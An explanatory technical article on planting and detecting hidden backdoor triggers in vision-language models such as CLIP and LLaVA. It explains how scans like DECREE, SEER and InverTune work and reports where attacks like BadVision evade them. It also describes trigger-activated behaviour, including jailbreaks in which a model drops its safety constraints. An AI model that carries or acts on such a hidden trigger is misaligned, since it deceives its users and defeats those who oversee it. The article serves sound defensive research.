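# Detecting hidden backdoor triggers in trained vision-language models

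## Hidden triggers in vision-language models and where they can sit

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some of these models match pictures with descriptions, while others caption photographs or answer questions about them. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be an image pattern, some words, or both, and usually only the attacker knows what it is. The target is the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. It can be a class label, a text, or a kind of behaviour, such as complying with requests the model would otherwise refuse.

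The risk falls mostly on people who use a model that someone else trained. One example is a hospital that downloads a checkpoint (the file with a trained model's weights) that a third party has fine-tuned for medical images. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a recipient has to work with. The hospital has all the weights, can put together a small set of clean images and prompts, and can get the original developer's official release of the same architecture. It does not have the training data, and it does not know whether the model has a backdoor or, if it does, what the trigger and target are. A hospital that pays an outside service to do the fine-tuning is in much the same position, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also considers this case.

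Standard benchmark scores cannot show whether a model has a backdoor. For the benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025), researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model that generates text from an image and a prompt, on data in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger phrase. The resulting models scored about 75 on a standard question-answering test, against 76.7 for the original. Their captioning score rose from 106 to about 126, though that metric is highly sensitive to the format and style of the answers. The models trained to respond to the phrase with a fixed refusal did so 100% of the time when it appeared in the prompt.

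### Contrastive and generative models

A contrastive model has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and training pulls the vectors of matching images and texts together. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP. It can classify a photograph by encoding the photograph and a phrase for each candidate label, then picking the phrase whose vector is closest to the photograph's. CLIP does not generate text. Its encoders are also used as components in other systems, such as image search and text-to-image generators.

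A generative vision-language model writes free text. Its structure is simple enough to follow from one end to the other, and *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) lays it out plainly. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and produces one vector per patch. A small network then maps each patch vector, independently of the others, into the space where the language model keeps its word embeddings. (Papers call this network a projector, an adapter or a connector; "connector" will do here.) The language model receives the converted patches together with the embedded question and processes them exactly as if they were words. In symbols, with image $x$ and question $q$, the answer is

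$$o = M(P(E(x)), q)$$

where $E$ is the vision encoder, $P$ the connector and $M$ the language model. In LLaVA-1.5 the connector is a two-layer network. Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, has a more elaborate one that also feeds visual features in through extra layers.

The vision encoder of a generative model is often the image encoder of a contrastive model. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's. A backdoor in a published CLIP encoder can therefore end up in a generative model even if the model's builder did nothing wrong.

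### A normal answer and a triggered one

Suppose the hospital's model is asked to describe a photograph of a dog on a beach, and it writes something like "A dog runs along the shore." Somebody then pastes a small coloured patch into a corner of the photograph and repeats the instruction, and the model writes "you have been hacked lol". Yang and colleagues planted this target sentence in their test models by fine-tuning only the connector on 3,000 image-question-answer examples. Some examples were clean, and others were stamped with the trigger and paired with the target. The patch version of the attack on LLaVA-1.5 produced the planted sentence on 99.41% of triggered images, a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR). *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents two attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, that work without the model's original training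 data.

The crudest variant replaces the whole answer. TrojVLM and VLOOD instead insert the target phrase into an otherwise normal caption. *BackdoorVLM* sorts the possible targets into five groups: a fixed refusal, an attacker's suffix after a correct answer, a jailbreak (the model drops its safety constraints), the swap of one concept for another, and a "perceptual hijack", where the model describes every triggered image as if it were one particular picture chosen by the attacker. A jailbreak has no fixed wording, because the answer depends on the harmful request and only the compliance stays constant. Detection methods that search for a backdoor's output may therefore miss it.

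In a contrastive model, the backdoor's target is a location in vector space. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text encoder that returns the vector for "cat" whenever the prompt contains the letter "V". Any application built on that encoder then behaves as though the user had typed "cat".

### Inspecting the data, the inputs or the model

Defences against backdoors attach at different points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish dataset-level, input-level and model-level methods.

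Dataset-level methods try to detect poisoned examples before training or to reduce their effect during training. They help whoever trains the model, but the hospital never had the dataset, and the seller may consider it private.

Input-level methods try to catch or neutralise triggered inputs as they arrive. The hospital could deploy one, but it would add overhead to every query, leave the backdoor in the weights, and protect better against some attacks than others. Yang and colleagues compared two recent methods of this type on LLaVA-1.5. Both cut the patch attack's success rate to 0%, but TrojVLM, which places its phrase inside a normal caption, still succeeded 50.0% of the time against one method and 11.7% against the other. An input filter also can't reveal a backdoor before the first triggered image arrives, so it can't help the hospital decide whether to install the model.

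Model-level detection examines a trained model to decide whether it contains a backdoor. It needs the weights and perhaps some clean inputs, which the hospital has. It is the hardest of the tasks because it has to find a backdoor without any examples of the trigger.

### Which part carries the backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in different parts of a vision-language model. *BackdoorVLM* lists ten published attacks on generative models and the parts each one trains. Five train only an adapter such as the connector, three train the language model and the connector, one trains the whole model, and only BadVision trains the vision encoder alone.

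That distribution reflects convenience more than any technical limit. One experiment in the same benchmark keeps the trigger (a small image patch) and the share of poisoned data (5%) fixed while varying which part of the model is trained. With a fixed refusal as the target, training only the vision encoder gave an attack success rate of 99.8%, training only the language model gave 99.6%, and training the language model and connector through LoRA gave 99.5%. LoRA is a lightweight fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns small matrices whose product is added to them. Results varied more with other targets. The perceptual hijack reached 85.6% through the vision encoder but only 45.7% through the language model, while swapping one concept for another worked better through the language model (64.0% against 41.4%). Where a backdoor sits is therefore partly related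 to what it does, but every location works for a simple target.

Both kinds of model have a *vision encoder*. A backdoor here makes the encoder output the wrong vectors for a triggered image, and the rest of the model then works from those vectors. One existing scan for image encoders, DECREE, searches for a trigger without class labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues credit it with strong results.

A scan of the vision encoder alone can miss a backdoor elsewhere in the model. Visual instruction tuning, the fine-tuning step that teaches a generative model to follow instructions about images, often leaves the encoder frozen; *BackdoorVLM* calls this common practice. The attack scenario in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes the language model, so the attacker can alter only the connector. If the encoder stayed frozen, its weights are identical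 to those in the official release. A clean scan result is then correct, but it provides no information about a backdoor in the connector or language model.

A check that takes less work should come first. Yang and colleagues point out that the original weights of the encoder and the language model are public, so anyone can compare them with the suspect's. If all the encoder's weights match the official release, the hospital can stop worrying about the encoder, as long as it trusts the release. If they differ, somebody trained the encoder. Honest fine-tuning changes weights too, so a difference doesn't prove there is a backdoor, but it makes an encoder scan worth running. Backdoors confined to the encoder do work in practice. In Yang and colleagues' test of BadVision, with the connector and language model frozen, the attack succeeded 96.88% of the time.

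Contrastive models such as CLIP have a text encoder, where the trigger is a word or a string of characters. Generative models of the LLaVA type feed prompts straight into the language model instead, so a scan built for CLIP's text encoder does not apply to them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built AMDET to scan text encoders. It searches continuous word embeddings because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with the trigger's length. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a trigger of $k$ tokens has $V^k$ candidates.

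An honest seller who adapts a model to X-rays will normally have changed the *connector*, so a difference from the official weights is not evidence of a backdoor. Yang and colleagues instead subtract the pretrained connector weights from the suspect's, extract the main directions of the change, and compare these with the directions that a few steps of clean fine-tuning produce. On LLaVA-1.5, under all six attacks they tried, most directions agreed to within 30 degrees, while one was more than 70 degrees off. Removing the deviant directions cut the attack success rate to 0%, using 64 clean samples. They offer this as a repair that a buyer can apply without knowing whether the model is backdoored. It doesn't show whether the model is backdoored, and using it for that would first require knowing how often an honestly fine-tuned connector, trained on unusual data, also has a direction that far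 off.

*The language model or its LoRA adapter.* Comparing weights again shows whether anything changed, but here too the change will often be innocent. If the seller ships the LoRA matrices as a separate file, the buyer can see which layers they modify. If the seller has merged them into the weights, the buyer can recover the change by subtracting the official release. When the language model has changed, the scan has to run the whole system. EntropyScan does this and measures how the language model's first layer spreads its attention over the image patches, and how far that pattern departs from the official model's on the same clean images.

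| Part | Found in | Suitable scans | What each scan requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | both kinds | weight comparison; trigger inversion on the encoder's output vectors | official encoder weights for the comparison; the suspect encoder and unlabelled images for the inversion |
| Text encoder | contrastive models | weight comparison; inversion over word embeddings (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | official weights for the comparison; the suspect encoder and ordinary prompts for the inversion |
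| Connector | generative models | attention scan (Ge and colleagues); trigger inversion through the whole model | clean images and prompts; also the official model for the attention scan, and a way to score answers for the inversion |
| Language model or LoRA adapter | generative models | weight comparison; attention scan; trigger inversion through the whole model | official weights for the comparison; otherwise the same as for the connector |

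The attention scan does not appear in the first row, although a corrupted vision encoder would plausibly disturb attention too. Ge and colleagues tested the scan against three attacks, Shadowcast, ImgTrojan and VL-Trojan. According to the list in *BackdoorVLM*, the original versions of these attacks do not train the vision encoder.

### How researchers score a scan

Researchers test a scan on models they already know to be clean or backdoored. Recall is the share of backdoored models that the scan flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are. All three depend on the threshold for flagging a model. AUC does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.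 Ge and colleagues report an average F1 of 98.5% and an AUC of 96.6%. AMDET has an F1 of 89.90% over 3,600 models. The two F1 values come from different models and attacks, so they do not show which method is better.

Precision in particular does not carry over from laboratory tests to a model hub, because it depends on the share of models that are backdoored. A scan that flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has a precision of 95% on a test set that is half backdoored. On a hub where one model in a hundred has a backdoor, its precision is about 16%, so most of the models it flags are clean.

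The attacker's training settings also affect whether a detector finds the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, which tested only text classifiers, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) changed just the learning rate, the number of training passes and the share of poisoned data. On one dataset, these changes reduced a detector's accuracy on backdoored models from 100% to 0%.

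### Trigger inversion

Several scans in the table rely on trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input change that makes the model behave as if a trigger were present. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the method in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) for image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list.

Making a clean classifier label an arbitrary image "stop sign" requires changing much of the image. If the classifier has a backdoor with "stop sign" as its target, adding the same small sticker to any image is enough. The smallest change that produces the target label on every image can therefore be no larger than the trigger, and attackers like small triggers because they are hard to notice. An ordinary adversarial example differs because its change is computed for one image and generally fails on others.

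To search for the change, one needs a formula for stamping a trigger onto an image:

$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\Delta$ is a pattern of pixel colours the same size as the image, and $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The original pixel is kept where $m$ is 0 and replaced by the pattern where $m$ is 1, and values in between blend the two. The mask is continuous so that the search can follow gradients, although no real sticker is half transparent like this.

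Neural Cleanse then picks a label $y$ and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell(y, f(x')) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is the classifier's error when $y$ counts as the right answer for every stamped image. The second is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The weight $\lambda$ changes during the search so that the stamp keeps sending more than 99% of the images to $y$. What comes out is the smallest stamp the search could find for that label.

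One label's mask size means little by itself, so the procedure runs again for every other label and compares the mask sizes. It calculates the median size and the median distance from that median, then multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. Each label's anomaly index is its own distance from the median size divided by this scaled distance. For example, if the median mask size is 100, the median distance is 10, and one label has a mask size of 30, that label's index is 70 / 14.826, or about 4.7. The procedure treats any label with an unusually small mask and an index above 2 as the target of a backdoor.

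Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this on six infected classifiers and their six clean counterparts. All the infected ones had an index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the target label. In a face recogniser with 1,283 people, it flagged the true target and 23 uninfected labels. Scanning that model took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per label. Dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

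The stamp found by inversion can activate the backdoor without looking like the attacker's. In four of the six infected models, it appeared in the right place and was roughly similar to the original trigger, though smaller. In the other two, it appeared elsewhere in the image and covered less than a fifth of the original trigger's area, but still activated the backdoor.

Trigger reconstruction can also find a working trigger where there is no backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a reconstructed trigger with near-perfect success for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the reconstruction for "airplane" looked like an airplane. This is a natural trigger, an input change that steers an honestly trained model as a planted trigger would. The search also sometimes gets stuck in a poor solution and misses a patch of exactly the kind it was designed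 to find.

For vision-language models, the larger obstacle is that Neural Cleanse loops over labels. An image encoder outputs a vector and has no labels, so *BadEncoder* (2021) could not apply Neural Cleanse to a backdoored encoder directly. It applied the method to classifiers built on the encoder instead, and the anomaly index stayed below 2 every time, so the backdoor went undetected. Later methods search the encoder's vectors without labels. A model that writes free text also has no finite list of answers to try one by one.

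## Reconstructing an image trigger through the vision encoder

Running Neural Cleanse on a classifier built on top of the encoder, the approach that failed in *BadEncoder*, works only if the classifier happens to include the attacker's target among its classes. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers on an encoder whose backdoor target was a picture of the digit one from a dataset of house numbers. On the house-number classifier, Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18, just above its threshold of 2. The index was 1.49 on a traffic-sign classifier and 1.23 on a classifier of everyday objects, because neither had the target among its classes. The buyer would therefore have to guess what kind of target the attacker chose before the scan could find it. Also, when CLIP labels a photograph by comparing it with captions, there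 is no separate classifier to scan.

DECREE scans the encoder's vectors directly and relies on a side effect of the backdoor. The attacker wants the encoder to map every triggered image to the target's vector, so triggered images also end up with nearly identical vectors. DECREE can search for this cluster without knowing the target's vector.

Feng and colleagues measured the effect with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Across 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images, a clean encoder gave an average similarity of 0.22, and stamping the same trigger on all of them raised it only to 0.29. With a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised the average from 0.24 to 0.99.

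### Searching for a stamp that makes images alike

DECREE builds its stamp from a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$, as Neural Cleanse does. (The paper prints the formula with the mask as the share of each pixel *kept*. Its later step of shrinking the mask only makes sense if $m$ is the share replaced, so that is the meaning here.) For a batch of $N$ clean images, with $x'_p$ the stamped version of image $p$ and $E$ the encoder, the average similarity is

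$$S(m,\Delta) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),\,E(x'_q)\big)$$

and the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(m,\Delta) > 0.99$$

Neither line contains a label or a target. A solution always exists, because a mask that covers the whole image turns every input into the same picture, which makes the vectors identical. Encoders differ in the smallest share of the image that the stamp has to replace.

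The search starts from a random mask and pattern. It stamps them on a batch of clean images, runs the batch through the encoder, and computes the average similarity. It then uses gradients to adjust the mask and pattern while the encoder's weights stay fixed. Over many rounds, it shrinks the mask as far as it can while keeping the similarity above 0.99. One search covers the whole encoder, whereas Neural Cleanse needs one per label. The code that Feng and colleagues released saves the reconstructed trigger, the final size of the mask and a log of the optimisation.

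The clean images need no labels. In the main tests, they were a small part of the encoder's training data, about 1,000 images. In one check, 50 images gave nearly the same mask size. A buyer usually has none of that data, so Feng and colleagues also scanned CIFAR-10 encoders using images from a different dataset. The scans still clearly separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. All their CLIP scans also used images from a different dataset, because OpenAI never published CLIP's training set.

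Varied photographs seem safer to use than a hospital's own X-rays. Chest X-rays look much more alike than everyday photographs, so their vectors may start out close together, and a small stamp could then be enough to bring them together even on a clean encoder.

### The threshold in pixels

To compare encoders with different input sizes, DECREE divides the mask's L1 norm (the sum of its values) by the largest L1 norm possible for an input to that encoder. The result is in effect the average mask value, or the share of the image that the stamp replaces. DECREE classifies an encoder as backdoored if this ratio is below 0.1.

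A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the 10% threshold corresponds to about 5,018 pixels, or a square of roughly 71×71. A solid 50×50 patch covers 2,500 pixels, or 5.0%, which is well under the threshold. The threshold square is about 106×106 on the 336×336 images that the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 takes, and about 10×10 on the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10. The mask can also be partly transparent. Blending the trigger into every pixel at 10% opacity gives the same ratio as the solid 71×71 square.

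The upper limit of 0.1 applies to the reconstructed mask, which can be much smaller than the attacker's patch. In one test the patch covered 19% of the image, but the search found a stamp with a ratio of 0.049 that had the same effect, probably because the encoder had learned to respond to only part of the patch.

Clean encoders can score close to DECREE's cut-off of 0.1. Sample reconstructions from clean encoders had ratios between 0.111 and 0.191, against 0.043 to 0.054 for backdoored encoders of the same types. Clean encoders therefore also have stamps that make them produce similar embeddings for all images, and some of these stamps replace only about a ninth of the picture. DECREE distinguishes these natural triggers from planted ones by size alone. The cut-off happened to fall between the two groups in these experiments, but no theory guarantees the same gap for a new architecture.

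### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones, with the same threshold throughout.

| Training data and target | Clean encoders | Wrongly flagged | Backdoored encoders | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, image as target | 75 | 2 | 225 | 0 |
| ImageNet, image as target | 12 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| CLIP's data, image as target | 12 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
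| CLIP's data, caption as target | 12 | 0 | 36 | 3 |

The detection rate was 99.1% and the false alarm rate was 1.8%. All three misses came from attacks that tie the trigger to a caption. In these attacks, the attacker uses many phrasings of the same caption ("a photo of a truck", "a blurry photo of a truck"), and Feng and colleagues think this spreads the triggered vectors out a little. A slightly higher threshold would have caught all three, but a buyer would have to know which kind of attack to expect before raising it.

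The results are very good, but the test set favored the method in a few ways. Two thirds of the encoders were small networks for 32×32 images. All of them were ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, whereas LLaVA's encoder is a vision transformer. The tests also included only strong backdoors, which for attacks with an image as the target meant a success rate of at least 99% on the intended task. The results therefore provide little evidence about weaker backdoors. Yan and colleagues found that training settings alone can hide a backdoor from a detector. They studied text classifiers, but their finding is still a reason to take the lack of tests on weaker backdoors seriously.

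Running time is not much of an obstacle. DECREE took 15 to 20 seconds on the small CIFAR-10 encoders. Neural Cleanse and ABS, another label-based scanner, took roughly 2 to 10 minutes on classifiers built from the same encoders, and each classifier first took more than an hour to train. Scanning a CLIP encoder will take longer, but it still needs only one search.

### Backdoors that DECREE misses

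DECREE assumes the trigger is a fixed patch that works on nearly any image. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail on triggers spread over the whole image. When they tested it on CTRL, an attack with such a trigger, the ratio was about 0.23, which counts as clean. The scan did detect CorruptEncoder, an attack with a patch-like trigger, with a ratio of about 0.08.

DECREE also needs the vectors of triggered images to be noticeably crowded together. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) reports that DECREE fails to detect an attack called Drupe, which gives triggered images vectors that blend in with those of ordinary images.

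An attacker who knows about the scan can try to design a backdoor that evades it. Feng and colleagues simulated this and produced a backdoored encoder with a ratio of 0.14, which is over the threshold and so passes the scan. But the attack's success rate on a downstream task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They took this as a sign that it is hard to evade the scan while keeping the backdoor strong.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports a later result that goes against that. Liu and Zhang ran DECREE on two vision transformers, CLIP's encoder and EVA, another widely used encoder. The versions backdoored with the older BadEncoder method scored below 0.1, while those backdoored with their own method, BadVision, scored 0.220 (CLIP) and 0.498 (EVA), close to the clean encoders' scores. The BadVision backdoors worked on 98% to 100% of triggered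 images.

Moving the threshold would not fix this. If the backdoored encoder scores about the same as the clean one, any cut-off that flags it will flag the clean encoder too. The experiment shows that an encoder with a strong backdoor can pass the scan, but it covers only two encoders, so it can't show how often DECREE would fail in general.

Even DECREE's success against BadEncoder is weaker than it looks. DECREE detected the backdoored CLIP encoder, but the backdoor worked on only about 2% of triggered images. A LLaVA model built on that encoder also did badly on clean images, so any benchmark would have shown that the encoder was broken. EVA is the fairer test, because BadEncoder worked on at least 99% of triggered images there, and DECREE detected it.

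### What a generative model inherits from its encoder

Liu and Zhang also tested generative models built on backdoored encoders. They put LLaVA-1.5 on a backdoored CLIP encoder and MiniGPT-4, another open generative model, on a backdoored EVA encoder. The language models themselves were clean.

An attack counted as successful if the main subject of the attacker's target picture appeared in the caption. On all five datasets, the attack succeeded for 100% of triggered images with LLaVA and for 98% or 99% with MiniGPT-4. On clean images, LLaVA lost only 1.4 points on average over eight benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have raised suspicion. With the trigger present, the average relative error on the same benchmarks was 77.6%.

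LLaVA still answered about 35% of the questions correctly on two question-answering benchmarks when the images carried the trigger, but much of that score probably came from guessing. More than a third of the questions have only two possible answers, and LLaVA scored 54% on those, close to chance. On open-ended questions it scored 14.73%.

*BackdoorVLM* calls this a perceptual hijack. The attack plants no fixed sentence, and its effect carries over into the model's answers to follow-up questions. The wording changes with every question, so a scan that tried possible output texts would have nothing definite to look for. When the backdoor is in the encoder, however, the target is roughly one point in vector space, and a method like DECREE can search for the crowding around it without reading any output. DECREE returns only a stamp and a ratio, so finding out what the target means takes a further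 step, which the next section covers.

The backdoor also transfers between models. Liu and Zhang put the backdoored CLIP encoder from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA into the 13-billion-parameter version and got a 100% success rate without further backdoor training. This also helps defenders a little, because one scan of a shared encoder covers every model built on it.

A classifier usually takes a short summary vector from the encoder, often of 512 numbers, but a generative model uses the encoder's internal vectors for the image patches, which Liu and Zhang put at more than 40,000 numbers in total. Someone checking an encoder for use in a LLaVA-type model should probably compute DECREE's similarities on the patch vectors, since the connector receives those.

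### Attempts to catch BadVision

As of October 2026, no published model-level scan seems to have been shown to recognise a BadVision encoder. Ge and colleagues (2026) inspect whole generative models, but they did not test their method on BadVision. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs triggers in CLIP classifiers, but for a different threat, in which the attacker tampers with the learned text prompts and leaves both encoders intact.

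Checking images one at a time does work against BadVision, at least partly. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts an image into 256 patches, masks them one after another in random order, and records the encoder's vector as the masking proceeds. The vector for a clean image drifts gradually, whereas the vector for a triggered image stays near the target until enough of the trigger is masked, then jumps. The method clusters the series of vectors and flags the image if it finds more than one cluster.

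On LLaVA-1.5 with a BadVision encoder, this flagged 97% of triggered images and 23.8% of clean ones. Hou and colleagues' method trains a decoder to rebuild images from their vectors and flags an image when the rebuilt version looks too different from the original. In the same test, it flagged only 7% of triggered images and 29.7% of clean ones.

A false alarm rate of 24% makes the check hard to use. Huang and colleagues put the trigger on 5% of their test images, and at that proportion only about 18% of the flagged images would carry it. In a hospital where triggered images are much rarer, nearly every alarm would be false. The check also adds about 3.2 seconds to the 9.9 seconds the model takes per image.

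Like any input filter, BackdoorIDS can't help the hospital decide whether to install the model, but its result shows that the BadVision backdoor strongly changes the encoder's behaviour once the right trigger is in the image. This means DECREE fails because its search doesn't find the trigger, and a better search might find it.

Until someone builds one, comparing the encoder with the official release is the more dependable check. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that this only takes a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. BadVision fine-tunes a public encoder, so if a seller passed the result off as the official release, a checksum would reveal the change in seconds.

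If the seller says that the encoder was fine-tuned, the buyer could put the official one back in. For clean images, the vectors from Liu and Zhang's backdoored CLIP encoder had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the official encoder's, so a model built on it might tolerate the swap fairly well. But the swap would also remove whatever the seller's honest fine-tuning had added, and for a model adapted to X-rays that could be much of what the hospital is paying for.

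## Searching for the image trigger and the target text together

DECREE does not reveal what the attacker's target means, but for CLIP the text encoder can help find out. If the embeddings of images stamped with the trigger all cluster around one point, the words whose embeddings are nearest that point should describe the target.

Trying the words one at a time would take too long. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2024) note in *SEER* that Neural Cleanse needs more than 10 hours for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and estimate that it would need about 20 days for the 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary. SEER searches for the stamp and the target at the same time, and scanned a CLIP model in under ten minutes on a single Nvidia P100, an older GPU.

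### How SEER searches

SEER assumes that the attacker fine-tuned only the image encoder, using triggered pictures paired with captions containing the target. If so, the text encoder's vectors still reliably indicate what each point in the embedding space means.

The first guess at the target's vector, $F_0$, is the average of the encodings of all vocabulary entries. Zhu and colleagues found that a random first guess often left the search stuck in a poor solution. The mask and the pattern both start at 0.5 for every pixel, so the starting trigger is a half-transparent grey layer over the whole image.

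SEER then adjusts the mask $m$, the pattern $\Delta$ and the target vector $F$ together to minimise

$$L(m,\Delta,F) = (1 - S) + \lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert F - F_0\rVert_2$$

where $S$ is the average cosine similarity between the stamped images and the target vector:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),\,F\big)$$

The first term pulls the stamped images and the target vector closer together. The second keeps the stamp small, and the third keeps the target vector from moving too far from the region where words lie. For clean images, Zhu and colleagues used 5,000 photographs from the public MSCOCO collection, without their labels.

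After each round, SEER ranks the whole vocabulary by similarity to the current target vector. In a model with the target "airplane", the entry "airplanes" rose from rank 34,662 to first after one round, and related words filled much of the top 20. On a clean model of the same architecture, the top 20 words were mostly unrelated and kept changing rank.

For a given stamp, the best-fitting target vector is the average direction of the stamped images' vectors. With that vector, SEER's similarity $S$ equals the square root of the average pairwise similarity that DECREE computes, so an $S$ of 0.95 corresponds to about 0.90 on DECREE's scale. DECREE fixes the similarity and shrinks the stamp, while SEER penalizes stamp size with a fixed weight and looks for the best trade-off between size and similarity.

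### What the score means

SEER converts the final similarity into an anomaly index:

$$AI = -\log(1 - S)$$

It counts a model as backdoored if the index is above 3. If the logarithm is natural, which fits the similarities in the paper, an index of 3 corresponds to a similarity of $S = 1 - e^{-3}$, or about 0.95. The clean versions of one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, had an average index of 2.63, or a similarity of about 0.93. The backdoored versions averaged 4.2, or a similarity of about 0.985.

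These similarities look close together, so the logarithm is used to spread them out. The clean models fell short of a perfect 1 by about 0.072 and the backdoored ones by about 0.015, a nearly fivefold difference.

A similarity of 0.93 on a clean model is still high. The search has found a fairly good natural trigger, so the verdict depends on telling a fairly high similarity from a very high one. It also depends on the weight $\lambda_1$, because a smaller penalty on large stamps would let the search reach higher similarities on clean models too.

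### The test on 100 CLIP models

Zhu and colleagues made ten clean and ten backdoored models for each of five combinations of attack and architecture. The attackers poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning images.

| Attack and trigger | CLIP version | Backdoored models detected | Target word found | Average index, clean | Average index, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, white square in a corner | RN101 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2.35 | 3.86 |
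| BadNet, white square in a corner | ViT-B/16 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2.63 | 4.2 |
| Blended, faint picture over the whole image | ViT-B/32 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.65 | 3.86 |
| Dynamic, patch in a random place | RN50x16 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.78 | 4.34 |
| BadEncoder, patch | RN50 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2.32 | 3.25 |

SEER detected 46 of the 50 backdoored models and flagged none of the 50 clean ones. It found all ten Blended backdoors, whose trigger covers the entire image. DECREE is poorly suited to triggers of this kind.

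The misses seem to have different causes. BadEncoder models averaged only 3.25, so it isn't surprising that some fell below 3. Dynamic models had the highest average, but the search still missed two. It may have found most of these backdoors clearly and got stuck on the other two. A patch that changes position is harder to find with a method that looks for one in a fixed place.

Zhu and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 after seeing that it roughly separated their clean models from their backdoored ones, then used it to score those same models. A threshold chosen this way nearly always does somewhat worse on new models. Even if they had fixed it beforehand, zero false alarms among 50 clean models would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The 100 models also all descend from five OpenAI checkpoints, so they vary less than 100 models from a public hub would.

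The average index for clean models ranged from 1.65 to 2.63 depending on the architecture, so a single threshold may not work for all of them. In a separate test on ViT-B/16, the index for a backdoored model was 4.2 with a 4×4 patch and 3.41 with a 16×16 patch. A buyer could get a better reference point by running SEER on the official release of the same architecture, though fine-tuning without a backdoor might also change the index.

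### What the recovered words tell a buyer

A person can check the ranked words, and a list headed by "airplanes" and other aviation terms is easier to interpret than a mask ratio. But the vocabulary consists of single words, fragments and symbols, so SEER can return only part of a phrase. It returned "stop" for the target "stop sign" and "table" for "on a table". A later section covers other problems with targets longer than a word. For "%", SEER returned "%)" with an index of 3.30, not far above the threshold.

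The top word can also be a word related to the real target. With a 24×24 patch and the target "basketball", "nba" ranked first and "basketball" second. A buyer should therefore read the list as a description of the target's subject.

A model may contain several backdoors. Zhu and colleagues planted two backdoors in one model, four in another and eight in a third, giving each backdoor its own patch and target word. SEER flagged all three models but identified only one target in each. Someone who repaired the eight-backdoor model against that target alone could leave the other seven backdoors in place.

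All of these tests used complete CLIP models. To scan the vision encoder of a LLaVA-type model, a buyer would have to pair it with CLIP's official text encoder. But SEER works on the summary vector that CLIP compares with text, and an attacker might corrupt the patch vectors that LLaVA uses without changing the summary vector much.

### InverTune: finding the text that a model falls towards

*InverTune*, which Sun, Li and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026, separates the two searches. It first identifies the target, then reconstructs a trigger for it.

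The identification uses a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes a model misclassify as many different images as possible. The search does not aim at any particular wrong answer. Writing $r$ for the perturbation, $T(t_k)$ for the vector of the text for label $k$, and $y$ for an image's true label, it maximises the average over images of

$$\max_{k\neq y}\cos\big(E(x+r),T(t_k)\big) - \cos\big(E(x+r),T(t_y)\big)$$

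while keeping $r$ below a fixed size. The expression is large when some wrong text fits the image much better than the right one does.

A backdoor makes one wrong text unusually easy to reach, so the search should move towards the attacker's target even if the target is not known in advance. Sun and colleagues then classify the images with and without the perturbation, using the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and pick the label whose share of the predictions the perturbation increases most.

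The paper also gives a proof that the perturbation becomes equivalent to the trigger. The proof assumes that the trigger shifts every image by roughly the same vector, and that this shift is the most efficient way to bring an image closer to any wrong text. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so most of the support for it has to come from the experiments.

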